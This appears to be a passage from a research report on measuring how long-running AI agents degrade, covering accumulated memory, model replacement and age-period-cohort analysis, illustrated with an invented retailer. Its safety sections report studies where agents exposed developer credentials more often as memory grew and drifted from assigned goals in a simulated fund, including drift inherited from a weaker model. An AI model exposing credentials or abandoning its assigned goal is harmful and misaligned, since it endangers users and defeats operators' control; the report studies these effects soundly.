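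Letting models keep more of their history did not help. When Froger and colleagues let them keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its fresh-session rate, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 and DeepSeek fell 15.1. This differs from AgingBench, where the newest models read the full history almost perfectly. But those histories were about 122,000 tokens long, and the answers were only names or numbers.

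On GAIA2, the state of the simulated phone also carried over, including any mistakes the agent had made in it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the agent's notes and its past actions. The two effects would also be combined for a retailer whose agent had entered wrong addresses in the order system, because clearing the agent's notes would not correct the addresses.

An agent can also improve as it runs longer. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of doctor agents on simulated patients, ran one agent through the same 500 records several times in the same order. It reports a pass rate of 5.6% without memory, 9.6% on the first run with memory and 28.4% on the third. By the third run, the agent had notes from two earlier attempts at the same records, so much of the gain may be a practice effect that would not carry over to new patients.

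### Safety as memory accumulates

Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied the number of past interactions in an office assistant's memory. Every 200 interactions, they gave the assistant the same 40 requests and counted the unsafe responses they could trace to memory. On two generated histories, from a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate rose to 30–50% for memory designs that searched widely through the past. It stayed mostly at 10–20% for a design that kept only recent material. The researchers built one of their sets of requests from cases where at least one design had failed in a pilot, so these figures don't estimate rates in ordinary use. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but showed the same rise.

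They also shuffled the order of the stored interactions, and most of the rise remained, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order. Shuffling within a snapshot does not distinguish the effect of having more memory from the effect of later interactions being riskier than earlier ones. Building each snapshot from a random sample of the whole history would separate these effects.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of accumulated text. The researchers gave agents with access to a developer's files a saved note about a routine task that could expose passwords or other credentials. They then surrounded the note with between 0 and 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless interactions. With the note unchanged, agents exposed credentials more often as the surrounding text grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the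 smallest increase. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two of 20 test tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on another.

### Long contexts and many steps

Other studies measure running time within a single task or conversation. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents stick to a goal in a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and then switch back to reducing emissions.

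Three of the four models handled the switch worse after a longer profit phase. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never invested in the wrong companies in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few holdings it should have sold. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents therefore seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

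All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure to abandon their goal, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run after 30 steps in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, several continued in the same direction.

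*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a far steeper decline with the number of steps. In the most realistic task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one link at a time. Seven of nine models always succeeded with two links, but with 16 links none succeeded more than a third of the time. Most of the models were from 2024 or based on designs from that year. They included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and six open models with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters. None is close to the models that companies now use for long tasks.

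A lower success rate on longer tasks is also not evidence that an agent gets worse as it runs. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $r$, and one error ruins the task, it completes $H$ steps with probability $r^H$. With $r = 0.95$, that is 90% for two steps and 44% for 16. The agent is equally reliable on every step, so α is zero.

Mittal's estimates for real benchmarks also need caution. The paper gives an average reliability $r$ of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The projection doesn't follow from the average alone, though averaging separate curves for different models and tasks could produce a figure higher than 2%.

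Researchers need the accuracy of each step to detect drift. Mittal found that it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but an early mistake can also make later steps wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a task in which a model keeps a running total. It counted a step as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. Accuracy still fell as runs went on.

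Researchers then rewrote the models' histories to vary the number of errors in them. With no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more errors. The inserted errors also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because shortening the context made performance worse. But shortening it also removed the agent's earlier working, so the experiment shows that discarding working can hurt performance and doesn't rule out an effect of length.

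In much longer runs, some agents collapse instead of declining smoothly. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse, and these rarely recover. The collapses show no clear connection with the context filling up. A single run could easily end either way, so a study of running time needs many copies of the agent.

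### The 42% figure from "Agent Drift"

Articles about drift often quote a 42% fall in task success from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). Rath simulated 847 workflows, modeled on the behavior of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not observe any deployed agents. Rath labels the figure a projection.

The 42% is also a relative fall, from 87.3% to 50.6%, or about 37 percentage points. The lower figure covers only the simulated systems that had fallen below a threshold on Rath's stability index, not all of them after months of use, and the higher figure covers those that had stayed above a higher threshold. The index includes errors and human interventions, so systems with low scores would be expected to perform worse. The simulation may suggest things to measure, but a retailer should not use 42% as a forecast or as a limit on α.

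### What carries over to live deployments

The studies increased different things, and an operator has to match each result to the right entry in its own log.

| Study | What increased | Range | Closest measure in a live log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Sessions, with competing facts | 8 to 50 in the main runs | Stored entries; memory rewrites |
| Froger and colleagues | Tasks without a reset | Up to 20 or 40 | Tasks since the session began |
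| Jiang and Colditz | Tasks with a notebook | 18 or 20 | Tasks since launch |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Stored interactions or text | Up to 20,000 tokens in the developer tests | Size of memory |
| Arike and colleagues | Steps spent on another goal | Up to 64 | Steps since the last change of instructions |
| Mittal | Steps in one task | 2 to 32 | Steps per task |

The rates of decline in these experiments do not apply to live agents. AgingBench packs the competing material of 200 sessions into its 50-session histories, so a 37-point fall over 42 sessions is weak evidence of how fast a live agent would decline. The retailer's web-shop agent had also been through 30,500 sessions and 366 memory rewrites by December, far more than any agent in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues consider a comparison with records from real deployments still to be done.

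The ways agents fail are more likely to carry over. Similar entries will compete in the retailer's memory as they do in AgingBench, and a summary with a word limit has to drop something as customers' histories grow. The retailer can look for these problems by keeping the original conversations and testing whether its agent answers correctly when given them.

The retailer narrowed its range for α earlier by assuming that running longer doesn't make an agent better. Given these experiments, that assumption would be risky for an agent that repeatedly handles similar cases, as the doctor agents did. It is easier to defend for an agent that stores every passage in memory and whose memory searches have already begun to return the wrong customers' orders. Even then, the evidence should come from the model the retailer uses, since GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna gave such different results on the same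 histories.

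## When the model is replaced during deployment

An agent's start date is fixed, like a person's birth cohort, but its model can change. An operator can replace the model in an agent that has run for months and leave its notes, files and customers as they were. Short experiments can avoid this by using one model throughout, but long ones usually can't because providers withdraw their models.

### How long a version stays in service

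Zhang and colleagues, who studied how quickly versions lose market share, also collected retirement dates for 141 dated snapshots of text models. The median snapshot stayed in service for 16 months. The median was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. For the 46 versions whose final retirement notice they could date, the notice came a median of 11 months after release. An operator therefore has perhaps five months between notice and shutdown, although the two medians come from different sets of versions.

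In a three-year study, an agent that started on a version's release day and moved to a newly released version at each shutdown would typically run on three models. Most agents start on a version that is already some months old, so their first replacement comes sooner. Comparisons between providers would also end early, because on these medians Google would shut down a model about eight months before OpenAI shut down one released on the same day.

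Many operators replace a model before it is shut down. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a new leading version entered an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after it went on sale. Customers there can switch easily, and companies that have tested one version carefully probably switch more slowly. Early replacement is rarely random, because an operator is likely to replace the model first in agents that are doing badly.

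A shutdown creates a different problem because it forces every agent on a version to change by the same date. If the retailer moves all its agents on December 1, a change in errors could come from the new model or from December's customers. The retailer can avoid this by moving agents on randomly chosen dates in the months between the notice and the shutdown. It can then compare agents that have moved with those still on the old version, as in a stepped-wedge trial. The analysis has to use the date each agent changed models as well as its start date, because an agent that has been running for a year may have been on its current model for only a week.

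### Three effects of a version

Once models can change, "the effect of the version" can mean three things:

| Effect | What differs between the agents | What it helps the retailer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version assigned at the start | The model on the first day, whatever happened later | Which model to launch agents on |
| Version now running | The model today, with the same stored state | Whether to replace the model and keep the notes |
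| What the first version left behind | The stored state, with the same model today | Whether to clear or rebuild the notes |

The first corresponds to an intention-to-treat analysis in medicine, which compares patients by the treatment a trial assigned them, even if some later stopped or switched. Suppose the retailer starts 100 warranty agents on Version 1 in June. By December, 75 of them have an error rate of 16% and the other 25 have a rate of 40%, so the average is 22%. (All the retailer's figures are invented.) The retailer gives the worst 25 a newer model, and their rate falls to 36%.

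If an analyst drops the 25 agents because they no longer run Version 1, that version appears to have an error rate of 16%. Keeping all 100 gives 21%, which is the error rate when the retailer launches agents on Version 1 and replaces the model in those that do badly. Neither figure is the error rate of Version 1 itself. Comparing the 21% with the figure for 100 agents randomly assigned to start on another model shows which launch version works better under that policy.

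The third effect resembles carryover in a crossover trial, in which each patient takes two treatments one after the other. If the first drug is still active when the second begins, it can distort the results for the second. Researchers usually leave a gap between the two, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. An agent's old notes don't fade by themselves, so waiting may not help. However, the operator can clear them at once.

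The first and third effects are easy to confuse. If the retailer moves two randomly assigned groups to the same new model on the same day, any remaining difference between them must come from what their first models left behind, which may include notes, entries in the order system or customers' habits.

### Changing the model that writes the memory

AgingBench, the test of agents' memory described earlier, includes a controlled replacement. Zhu and colleagues let one model build a memory for 30 sessions, then had another model from the same family do all later writing and rewriting. The memory carried over unchanged, and the original model continued to answer the questions. A paired run used the same history and the original model throughout. The loss from the replacement is

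$$L = \text{share of facts kept without the swap} - \text{share kept with it}$$

Both shares are measured at session 50 and count only facts that were in memory at session 8. Because the two runs are identical until session 30, ordinary forgetting appears in both and cancels out. The table gives $L$ in percentage points. A positive number means the swap caused additional facts to be lost, and a negative number means it saved some. The first model in each heading built the memory and the second took over.

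| Memory system | GPT-4o mini → GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna → GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 → 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 → 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-managed | −21 | 18 | −1 | 0 |
| Summarize | −3 | 24 | 22 | −5 |
| Consolidating | 7 | −1 | 64 | −4 |

Naive RAG scores zero because no model writes its memory. In MemoryOS and Mem0, a model writes the entries, but a new model mostly adds entries and leaves the old ones unchanged. The last three systems let the new model rewrite or delete what the old one stored, so the direction of the swap matters a great deal. GPT-6 Luna saved 21 points' worth of facts when it took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, while the opposite swap lost 18 points' worth.

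Switching to a newer model can increase memory loss. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in managing the consolidating memory, the memory lost 64 points more than it would have under the older model. This fits the results without a swap, where the memory lost 88% of its facts under Haiku 5.5 and 30% under Haiku 4.5. Switching from Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 made little difference, probably because Haiku 5.5 had already dropped most of the facts by session 30.

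The results varied widely between histories. The standard errors are about 7 and 6 points for the notebook's 21 and 18 points, and about 12 points for the summarizing memory's 24. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the first two figures, but not their exact size.

The test isolates the effect of the version now writing the memory. It counts the facts that survive in the memory, not correct answers, and it uses the same model to read the memory throughout. When the retailer replaces an agent's model, it will usually change both the model that writes the memory and the model that reads it.

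### Reading notes that another model wrote

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well models use each other's notes. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the same 48 invented histories. Each model wrote notes, then answered 160 questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's.

Qwen answered 47% of the questions correctly from its own notes and 34% from Llama's. Llama answered 38% correctly from its own notes and 48% from Qwen's. Inheriting the other model's notes therefore lowered Qwen's score by 13 points and raised Llama's by 10. The average effect is close to zero, so an operator who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that notes transfer safely.

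The quality of the notes seems to matter more than whether the model reading them also wrote them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 65%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered nothing. When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, swapping models changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point or less. But the researchers had designed the fields to suit these histories, and real customers' conversations would fit them less neatly.

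Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes. Rewriting them without the original history never raised accuracy to 90% of what the new model reached with its own notes. With the history available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. The retailer should keep the original conversations if its privacy rules allow, and check before replacing the model that the new one can rebuild the notes from them.

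Notes that helped an earlier model may also hurt a stronger model that replaces it. *REM* gave five coding models the same document of past experience. The three weaker models solved 1 to 4 percentage points more tasks with it, but the two strongest solved fewer, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

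An agent can leave its replacement a course of action as well as information. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon and colleagues reused the simulated investment fund from the earlier study of goal drift. The agent was told to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to cut emissions. The seven newer models and model settings resisted this pressure when they ran alone, so the runs in which they took over from GPT-4o mini are a more informative test.

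In one trading experiment, the researchers took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted toward low-emission stocks and had each newer model continue it for 10 more steps. In a second, the instructions set emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps and profit as the goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini ran the emissions phase and the first 10 steps of the profit phase, and a newer model ran the next 10. The researchers usually ran each trading experiment ten times. They also built an emergency-room simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients first, and ran each experiment in it five times.

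| What GPT-4o mini left | Which models recovered |
|---|---|
| Fund: 30 steps under pressure | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did so consistently; Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took on the drift |
| Fund: temporary goal of 16 steps | Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning setting of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so consistently |
| Fund: temporary goal of 32 steps | Only GPT-5.1 did so consistently |
| Emergency room: pressure | All but Qwen3-235B largely recovered |
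| Emergency room: temporary goal | All but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered fully |

The drift score helps explain the difference between the two settings. When the whole budget is in stocks, the score equals the share of money in stocks that don't serve the goal. A model that inherits 60 million dollars in the wrong stocks and 40 million in the right ones starts at 0.6. If it puts the next 50 million in the right stocks but sells nothing, its score is still 60/150, or 0.4. After the temporary goal, many models did roughly this, recognizing the new goal and investing new money correctly but keeping the old holdings.

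Some of the inherited drift was therefore in the fund's portfolio rather than in the conversation. The emergency-room queue is easier to correct because the agent can reorder it at any step. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is the main reason recovery was better there, though the runs also differed in length and in the values at stake.

A model's own history can also have this effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard setting consistently kept pursuing profit. Having the successors take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had kept to its goal would help show whether they were responding to the drift or to another model's writing.

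All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the first experiment's results depend on a single inherited history. The retailer should repeat the experiment with its own models rather than use these results to predict which ones are safe.

### The swap design

The retailer can measure the effect of replacing the model by testing four combinations of model and stored state on the same date. Three of the error rates below come from the earlier warranty example, in which Version 1 started in June and Version 2 was current in December. The fourth, 20%, comes from copies of the June agents that run Version 2 with Version 1's notes.

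| December error rate | Inherited notes | Empty stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 22% | 16% |
| Version 2 | 20% | 12% |

As before, Version 2 is 4 points better in a new agent, and the notes add 6 points to the errors of Version 1, which wrote them. The fourth figure allows two more comparisons:

- **Same notes, different model:** 22 − 20 = 2 points. This is the gain from replacing the model and keeping the notes.
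- **Version 2, with and without notes:** 20 − 12 = 8 points. This is the harm the same notes do to the new model.

The old notes mask half of Version 2's advantage, so a retailer that simply upgraded its agents would see errors fall only from 22% to 20% and conclude that the upgrade was barely worthwhile.

The notes cost Version 2 two points more than they cost Version 1. This difference between differences is called an interaction, and it takes far more data to detect than the effects themselves. With the sample-size formula used earlier, about 670 independent tasks in each group are enough to detect the 6 points. Detecting the 2-point interaction takes

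$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1716 + 0.1344 + 0.1600 + 0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 11{,}200$$

independent tasks in each of the four groups. Giving all four groups the same tasks reduces this number. But the retailer doesn't need to prove the interaction to choose the best of the four combinations.

The 8 points also may not all be due to Version 1 having written the notes, because Version 2 might do worse with any six months of notes, even its own. To separate the two effects, the retailer can replay the same six months with Version 2 writing the notes. If the error rate is then 15%, 3 of the 8 points come from using accumulated notes and the other 5 from Version 1 having written them. In that case, the retailer should rebuild the notes from the original conversations rather than replace the memory system.

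Coding agents provide the closest real example. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one model started a software repair and another finished it. The second model received both the conversation and the partly edited code, only the code, or neither. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven handoff points.

| What the second model received | Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna |
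|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.2 | 54.6 | 83.7 | 63.6 |
| Code only | 72.4 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Code and conversation | 69.2 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 81.0 |

Opus and Sol, the stronger models, did best when they started afresh, while Haiku and Luna did best when they inherited everything from a stronger model. Inheriting the leftover code lowered Opus's score by 6.8 points, and inheriting the conversation lowered it by another 3.2. Sol's loss came mostly from the conversation, so clearing only the conversation would have recovered most of Sol's loss but only about a third of Opus's. However, these agents inherited part of a single task, and inheriting months of notes may have different effects.

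In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models each write the last reply in conversations begun by each of the others. On a test of following instructions, taking over a conversation changed the second model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with conversations in which it wrote every reply. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 ordered pairs, compared with about four expected by chance.

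The sum of two scores, one for the model that started the conversation and one for the model that finished it, explained 74% of the variation between pairs on this test and 70% on a question-answering test. An operator could use such scores to decide which replacements to test first, but it should still test the replacement it plans to make, in the same direction.

### Agents whose weights keep changing

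The swap design needs distinct old and new versions, but if an agent's weights update while it works, there may be no clear point at which one version ends and the next begins. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that users may then no longer have the model that was tested for safety. In January 2026 it judged that this kind of learning had not yet reached leading models at scale.

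Very frequent updates are already in use, though. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it produces a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, of its Composer model every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns them into a training signal and adjusts all the weights. At that pace, an agent that ran for 183 days could pass through as many as 880 checkpoints.

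The classification of such changes depends on which agents receive them. If a provider updates one shared model, all agents change together, so the updates are part of the calendar period. The retailer can still separate the updates from other changes if someone saves the checkpoints. Suppose that in December a long-running agent on the current weights gets 18% of tasks wrong, a new agent on those weights gets 13% wrong, and a new agent on June's weights gets 16% wrong. The stored state then adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, and the updates since June have lowered a new agent's error rate by 3 points.

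If each agent instead updates its own weights from its own work, the weights become part of its stored state, and their effect counts as part of the effect of running time. The starting version is still clearly defined as the weights on the first day. But clearing the notes no longer resets the agent, because some of what it learned is in the weights. The retailer can test all four combinations of weights (original or current) and notes (empty or current). Restoring the original weights also removes useful learning, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful pattern.

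Testing on copies that are discarded afterward matters even more here, since a test could otherwise change the agent's weights. The log should record which checkpoint produced each answer. The Initiative also proposes logging what a model has learned, limiting how far it may move from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it when it crosses that limit.

An analyst might replace the version label with the number of updates since launch, but if every agent updates its own weights every five hours, that number is running time in another unit, and the age-period-cohort identity applies again. The operator can separate the two by pausing updates in randomly chosen agents, so that agents with the same running time have weights that have changed by different amounts.

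## Where the separation breaks down

The fresh-start control divided the warranty agent's 12 added points into 6 for running time and 6 for the calendar period. That division assumes that the two effects add together and that agents don't affect one another's work. A claim about agents in general also requires a sample that still includes the worst-performing agents and covers enough versions. Ordinary deployments can violate any of these conditions, often without making the results look odd.

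### When new conditions make old notes worse

Suppose the retailer copies its December agent, notes included, and replays June's archived tasks to it, with June's policies and tool responses. The copy gets 13% wrong, which completes the table:

| | June's environment | December's environment | Cost of the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Agent with six months of running time | 13% | 22% | 9 points |
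| Cost of running time | 3 points | 6 points | |

Running time lowers the score by 3 points in the old environment and 6 in the new one, so it has no single effect. This is an interaction, like the one between Version 2 and the old notes. A note about a 24-month warranty does little harm while the warranty still lasts 24 months. Once the retailer shortens it to 12, the note leads a long-running agent to make wrong decisions, while a new agent doesn't have the note.

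The retailer can split the 12-point rise from 10% to 22% equally between calendar period and running time, or attribute 9 points to calendar period and 3 to running time. Both are correct. The splits differ because 3 points (22 − 16 − 13 + 10) arise only when old notes and new conditions are combined. A reset would remove 6 points and a return to June's conditions would remove 9. These add up to 15, more than the 12-point rise, because either remedy removes the shared 3 points. The relevant figure for deciding whether to reset agents in December is 6. An operator who measured the effect of running time only in June would have found 3 points and might have decided that resets weren't worth the trouble.

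The size of an interaction also depends on whether error rates are compared as ratios or in percentage points. Running time multiplies errors by 1.3 in June's environment and by about 1.4 in December's, so its relative effect is almost the same in both. The retailer should use percentage points because it pays for each mishandled claim.

If errors in a log rise more among older agents than among younger ones after a dated change, the cause may be an interaction. A curved effect of running time could produce the same difference, so the analyst has to check that agents passing through the same ages on other dates did not show it. An experiment with all four combinations is more reliable. Detecting the 3-point interaction takes about 4,400 independent tasks in each of the four groups, by the formula used for the swap design.

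The 13% also needs checking, because some of the copy's mistakes may come from notes on rules that did not exist in June. An agent that spends six replayed months in unchanging June conditions would have no such notes. If it scores better than 13%, the copy's notes on later rules probably explain part of the 3 points.

### A model built on interactions

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, make interactions the center of the analysis. They start from Ryder's idea that cohorts diverge when a social change affects people of different ages differently. On this view a cohort effect is an interaction between age and period, rather than a third effect alongside them. For agents, their model is

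$$Y_{ap} = \mu + A_a + P_p + I_{ap}$$

Here $A_a$ is the average effect of having run for $a$ months, $P_p$ is the average effect of date $p$, and $I_{ap}$ is what remains for agents with that running time on that date. Each start group's observations lie along one diagonal of the table, so the group's effect is the set of $I_{ap}$ terms on that diagonal.

The analysis first tests whether the interaction terms as a whole explain anything, then tests each cohort's terms separately. Finally, it averages each cohort's terms and checks whether they grow or shrink as the cohort ages. Luo and Hodges applied this to American women's participation in the labor force from 1990 to 2017. White women born around 1950 to 1960 worked or looked for work more than their ages and the dates would predict, and the gap widened as they got older. Those born around 1965 to 1980 did so less than predicted, and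 that gap also widened with age.

The third step would be useful for agents because the standard additive model gives each start group one constant for all running times. It can't represent a version that starts well but gets worse as it runs because it keeps poor notes. In the model with $I$ terms, that version's terms would rise along its diagonal.

The model cannot detect a steady trend across start groups. The mixed-causes explanation fits every entry in the retailer's original table using only running time and the calendar, which leaves nothing for the interaction terms to explain, so the first test would find no start-group effect. Yet the same table also fits the harder-environment explanation, in which every new version makes two fewer errors per 100 than the one before.

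Fosse and Winship show that when a model has main effects only for age (running time) and period, those two estimates also include the linear part of the cohort (starting version) effect. If α, π and γ are the linear effects of age, period and cohort, the age slope estimates α − γ and the period slope estimates π + γ, with some bias if the cohort effect is curved.

Luo and Hodges don't consider this a failure, because they never meant the model to recover separate additive effects or solve the identification problem. Applied researchers can still mistake it for a solution. *Age-period-cohort analysis of low birth weight, early-term delivery, induction, and cesarean-section*, a study of American births, cites the model's ability to address that problem as the reason for choosing it.

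Their definition of a cohort effect also fits agents less well than people. A new version may be better from its first day because its developer trained it better, even if nothing in the world has affected older and younger agents differently. An operator choosing a version needs to know about that difference. The definition also combines two problems with different remedies. If a start group stands out because its version is poor, the operator should change the version. If it stands out because a rule changed halfway through an ordinary version's deployment, the operator should correct the notes.

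The data also cannot show that start groups are the right factor to treat as an interaction. Luo and Hodges acknowledge that treating age or period that way instead would give an identical fit. They justify their choice by theory, and an operator would need its own reasons for making the same choice.

A cohort with only one or two entries in the table provides little evidence of how its agents change over time, so the August and September agents in the retailer's log can't be used for this purpose. When the outcome is continuous and each entry is a single average, the analyst can't separate the interaction terms from noise, and so should keep the results for individual agents. If notes help in June but do harm in December, the average effect of running time may be close to zero, which describes neither month.

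### When the worst agents leave

Suppose 100 agents start together. Fifty make errors on 10% of tasks and 50 on 30%, for an average of 20%. The retailer then retires 25 of the worse agents. The average for the remaining 75 is

$$\frac{50 \times 10 + 25 \times 30}{75} = 16.7\%$$

No agent has changed, but the group looks 3.3 points better. If the retailer compares these agents with a new start group that still averages 20%, running longer will appear to make agents more accurate.

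Following each agent separately removes this error if the agents differ only by a fixed amount. It removes only part of the error if managers retire the agents that are getting worse. Suppose half the agents worsen by 2 points a month and half stay the same, so the average decline is 1 point a month. If managers retire half of the worsening agents, the average decline among the remaining agents is 0.67 points a month.

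Studies of people have the same difficulty. Luo and Hodges describe a "survivor effect", in which harsh early conditions kill the frailest members of a cohort and leave the rest looking healthy in old age. Fosse and Winship found in American survey data that attachment to a political party strengthened until about age 65 and then weakened. They note that differences in mortality could explain the weakening.

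*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, the Moltbook study, reports its losses in unusual detail:

| Requirement | Accounts left |
|---|---|
| Any account in the records | 181,946 |
| At least 15 days between registration and last activity | 135,860 |
| No more than one silence of over seven days | 96,659 |
| At least ten posts or comments | 38,199 |
| A regular posting schedule | 30,076 |
| Usable data in each of the first four weeks | 1,793 |
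| Usable data in each of the first eight weeks | 520 |

Many of these accounts posted a handful of times and stopped, and some registered too late to be observed for eight weeks, so not all of them were retired agents. But the agents that lasted were already different in their first week. Median diversity that week was 0.17 for the 30,076 agents and 0.52 for the 2,525 that had at least four usable weeks and an identifiable owner. Nearly all the 30,076 had a linked owner's account, so the four-week requirement probably explains most of the gap.

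With a gap this large, the loss of agents could reverse the apparent trend. An analyst who averaged over whichever agents were active each week could see diversity rise steeply as the repetitive agents dropped out, even while the typical surviving agent was becoming less varied. The researchers avoided this by using balanced groups, which contain the same agents every week, but the resulting slopes describe only agents that lasted. If owners tended to abandon the agents whose writing was narrowing fastest, the decline among all agents would have been steeper than these slopes show. The researchers call the group of 520 the most selected.

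To check for this problem, the retailer can take a month when all its agents were running and compare the agents that later left with those that stayed. If their error rates or trends already differed, the later averages need correcting. There are three ways to do this.

**Weighting** lets the remaining agents stand in for similar ones that left. Half of the worse group remains in the example, so each of those 25 agents counts twice:

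$$\frac{50 \times 10 + 25 \times 2 \times 30}{100} = 20\%$$

A study can give extra weight to agents that stayed in service so that they stand in for similar agents that were retired. This works if the retired agents would have gone on performing like the ones that stayed. It fails if managers used information missing from the log to pick out agents that were about to deteriorate. It is impossible if managers retired every agent of some kind, because no similar agents remain to be weighted.

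Bounds on the average error rate require weaker assumptions. If the retailer knows nothing about how the 25 retired agents would now perform, their error rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the average for all 100 agents lies between 12.5% and 37.5%. If it can justify a range of 10% to 40% for the retired agents, the average lies between 15% and 22.5%.

It is best to follow up retired agents, and saved snapshots make this possible. However, the snapshot of an agent retired in September contains only the notes it had by then, so testing it in December shows how it would do if it had learned nothing since. To find out how retired agents would have developed, the retailer can keep a random sample of them running on copies of real work, without affecting customers.

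### When agents change one another's environment

A fresh-start control has no notes of its own, but from its first day it works in an environment that older agents may have changed. They may have left wrong entries in the order system, and their customers may have learned to phrase requests in a certain way or to ask for a human immediately.

Suppose that 2 of the 6 points that the retailer attributed to the calendar come from errors that its older agents left in warranty records. Those records affect new and old agents alike, so the damage doesn't show up when the two are compared on the same date. The difference between 22% and 16% still correctly measures how much resetting one agent would help. But the agents' months of operation have added 8 points, not 6, and the outside world has added only 4. To recover all 8, the retailer has to reset the agent and correct the records.

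Older agents can also help the new agents used as a control. If the older agents have corrected mistakes in a shared help file, the new agents benefit too, so comparing the two groups understates what the older ones have contributed.

Moltbook is an extreme case because agents there spend their time reading and answering one another. One owner warned that, without outside material, the result is "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents". Of 50 owners who answered a survey question, 34 said that other agents' reactions had influenced their own agents quite a bit or a great deal. If older agents' posts become repetitive the longer they run, an agent that joins later reads repetitive posts from its first day. An effect of running time in the older agents would then reach new agents as an effect of calendar period.

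The researchers looked for influence of this kind in 89 communities on the platform. They counted an agent as novel if it ranked in the top quarter both for how varied its writing was and for how much it differed from other agents' writing. When the share of novel agents in a community rose by one percentage point, the diversity of everyone else's posts was 0.34% higher, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.66%. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but the interval excluded zero in only two. They point out that the association could also have a shared cause, such as a topic that attracted novel agents and made other agents' posts more varied.

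It would be a warning sign if the retailer's new agents did worse where older agents had worked longer, even with the same version, date and kind of customer. The retailer can test this with **separate environments**. It makes two copies of the warranty system before the first launch, then sends both the same outside changes, such as new rules and products. Agents handle the claims in one copy and people handle them in the other. In December, the retailer starts a fresh agent in each. If the error rate is 16% in the agents' copy and 14% in the people's copy, the agents' earlier work has probably added the 2 points, unless the people's work improved or damaged the records in their copy.

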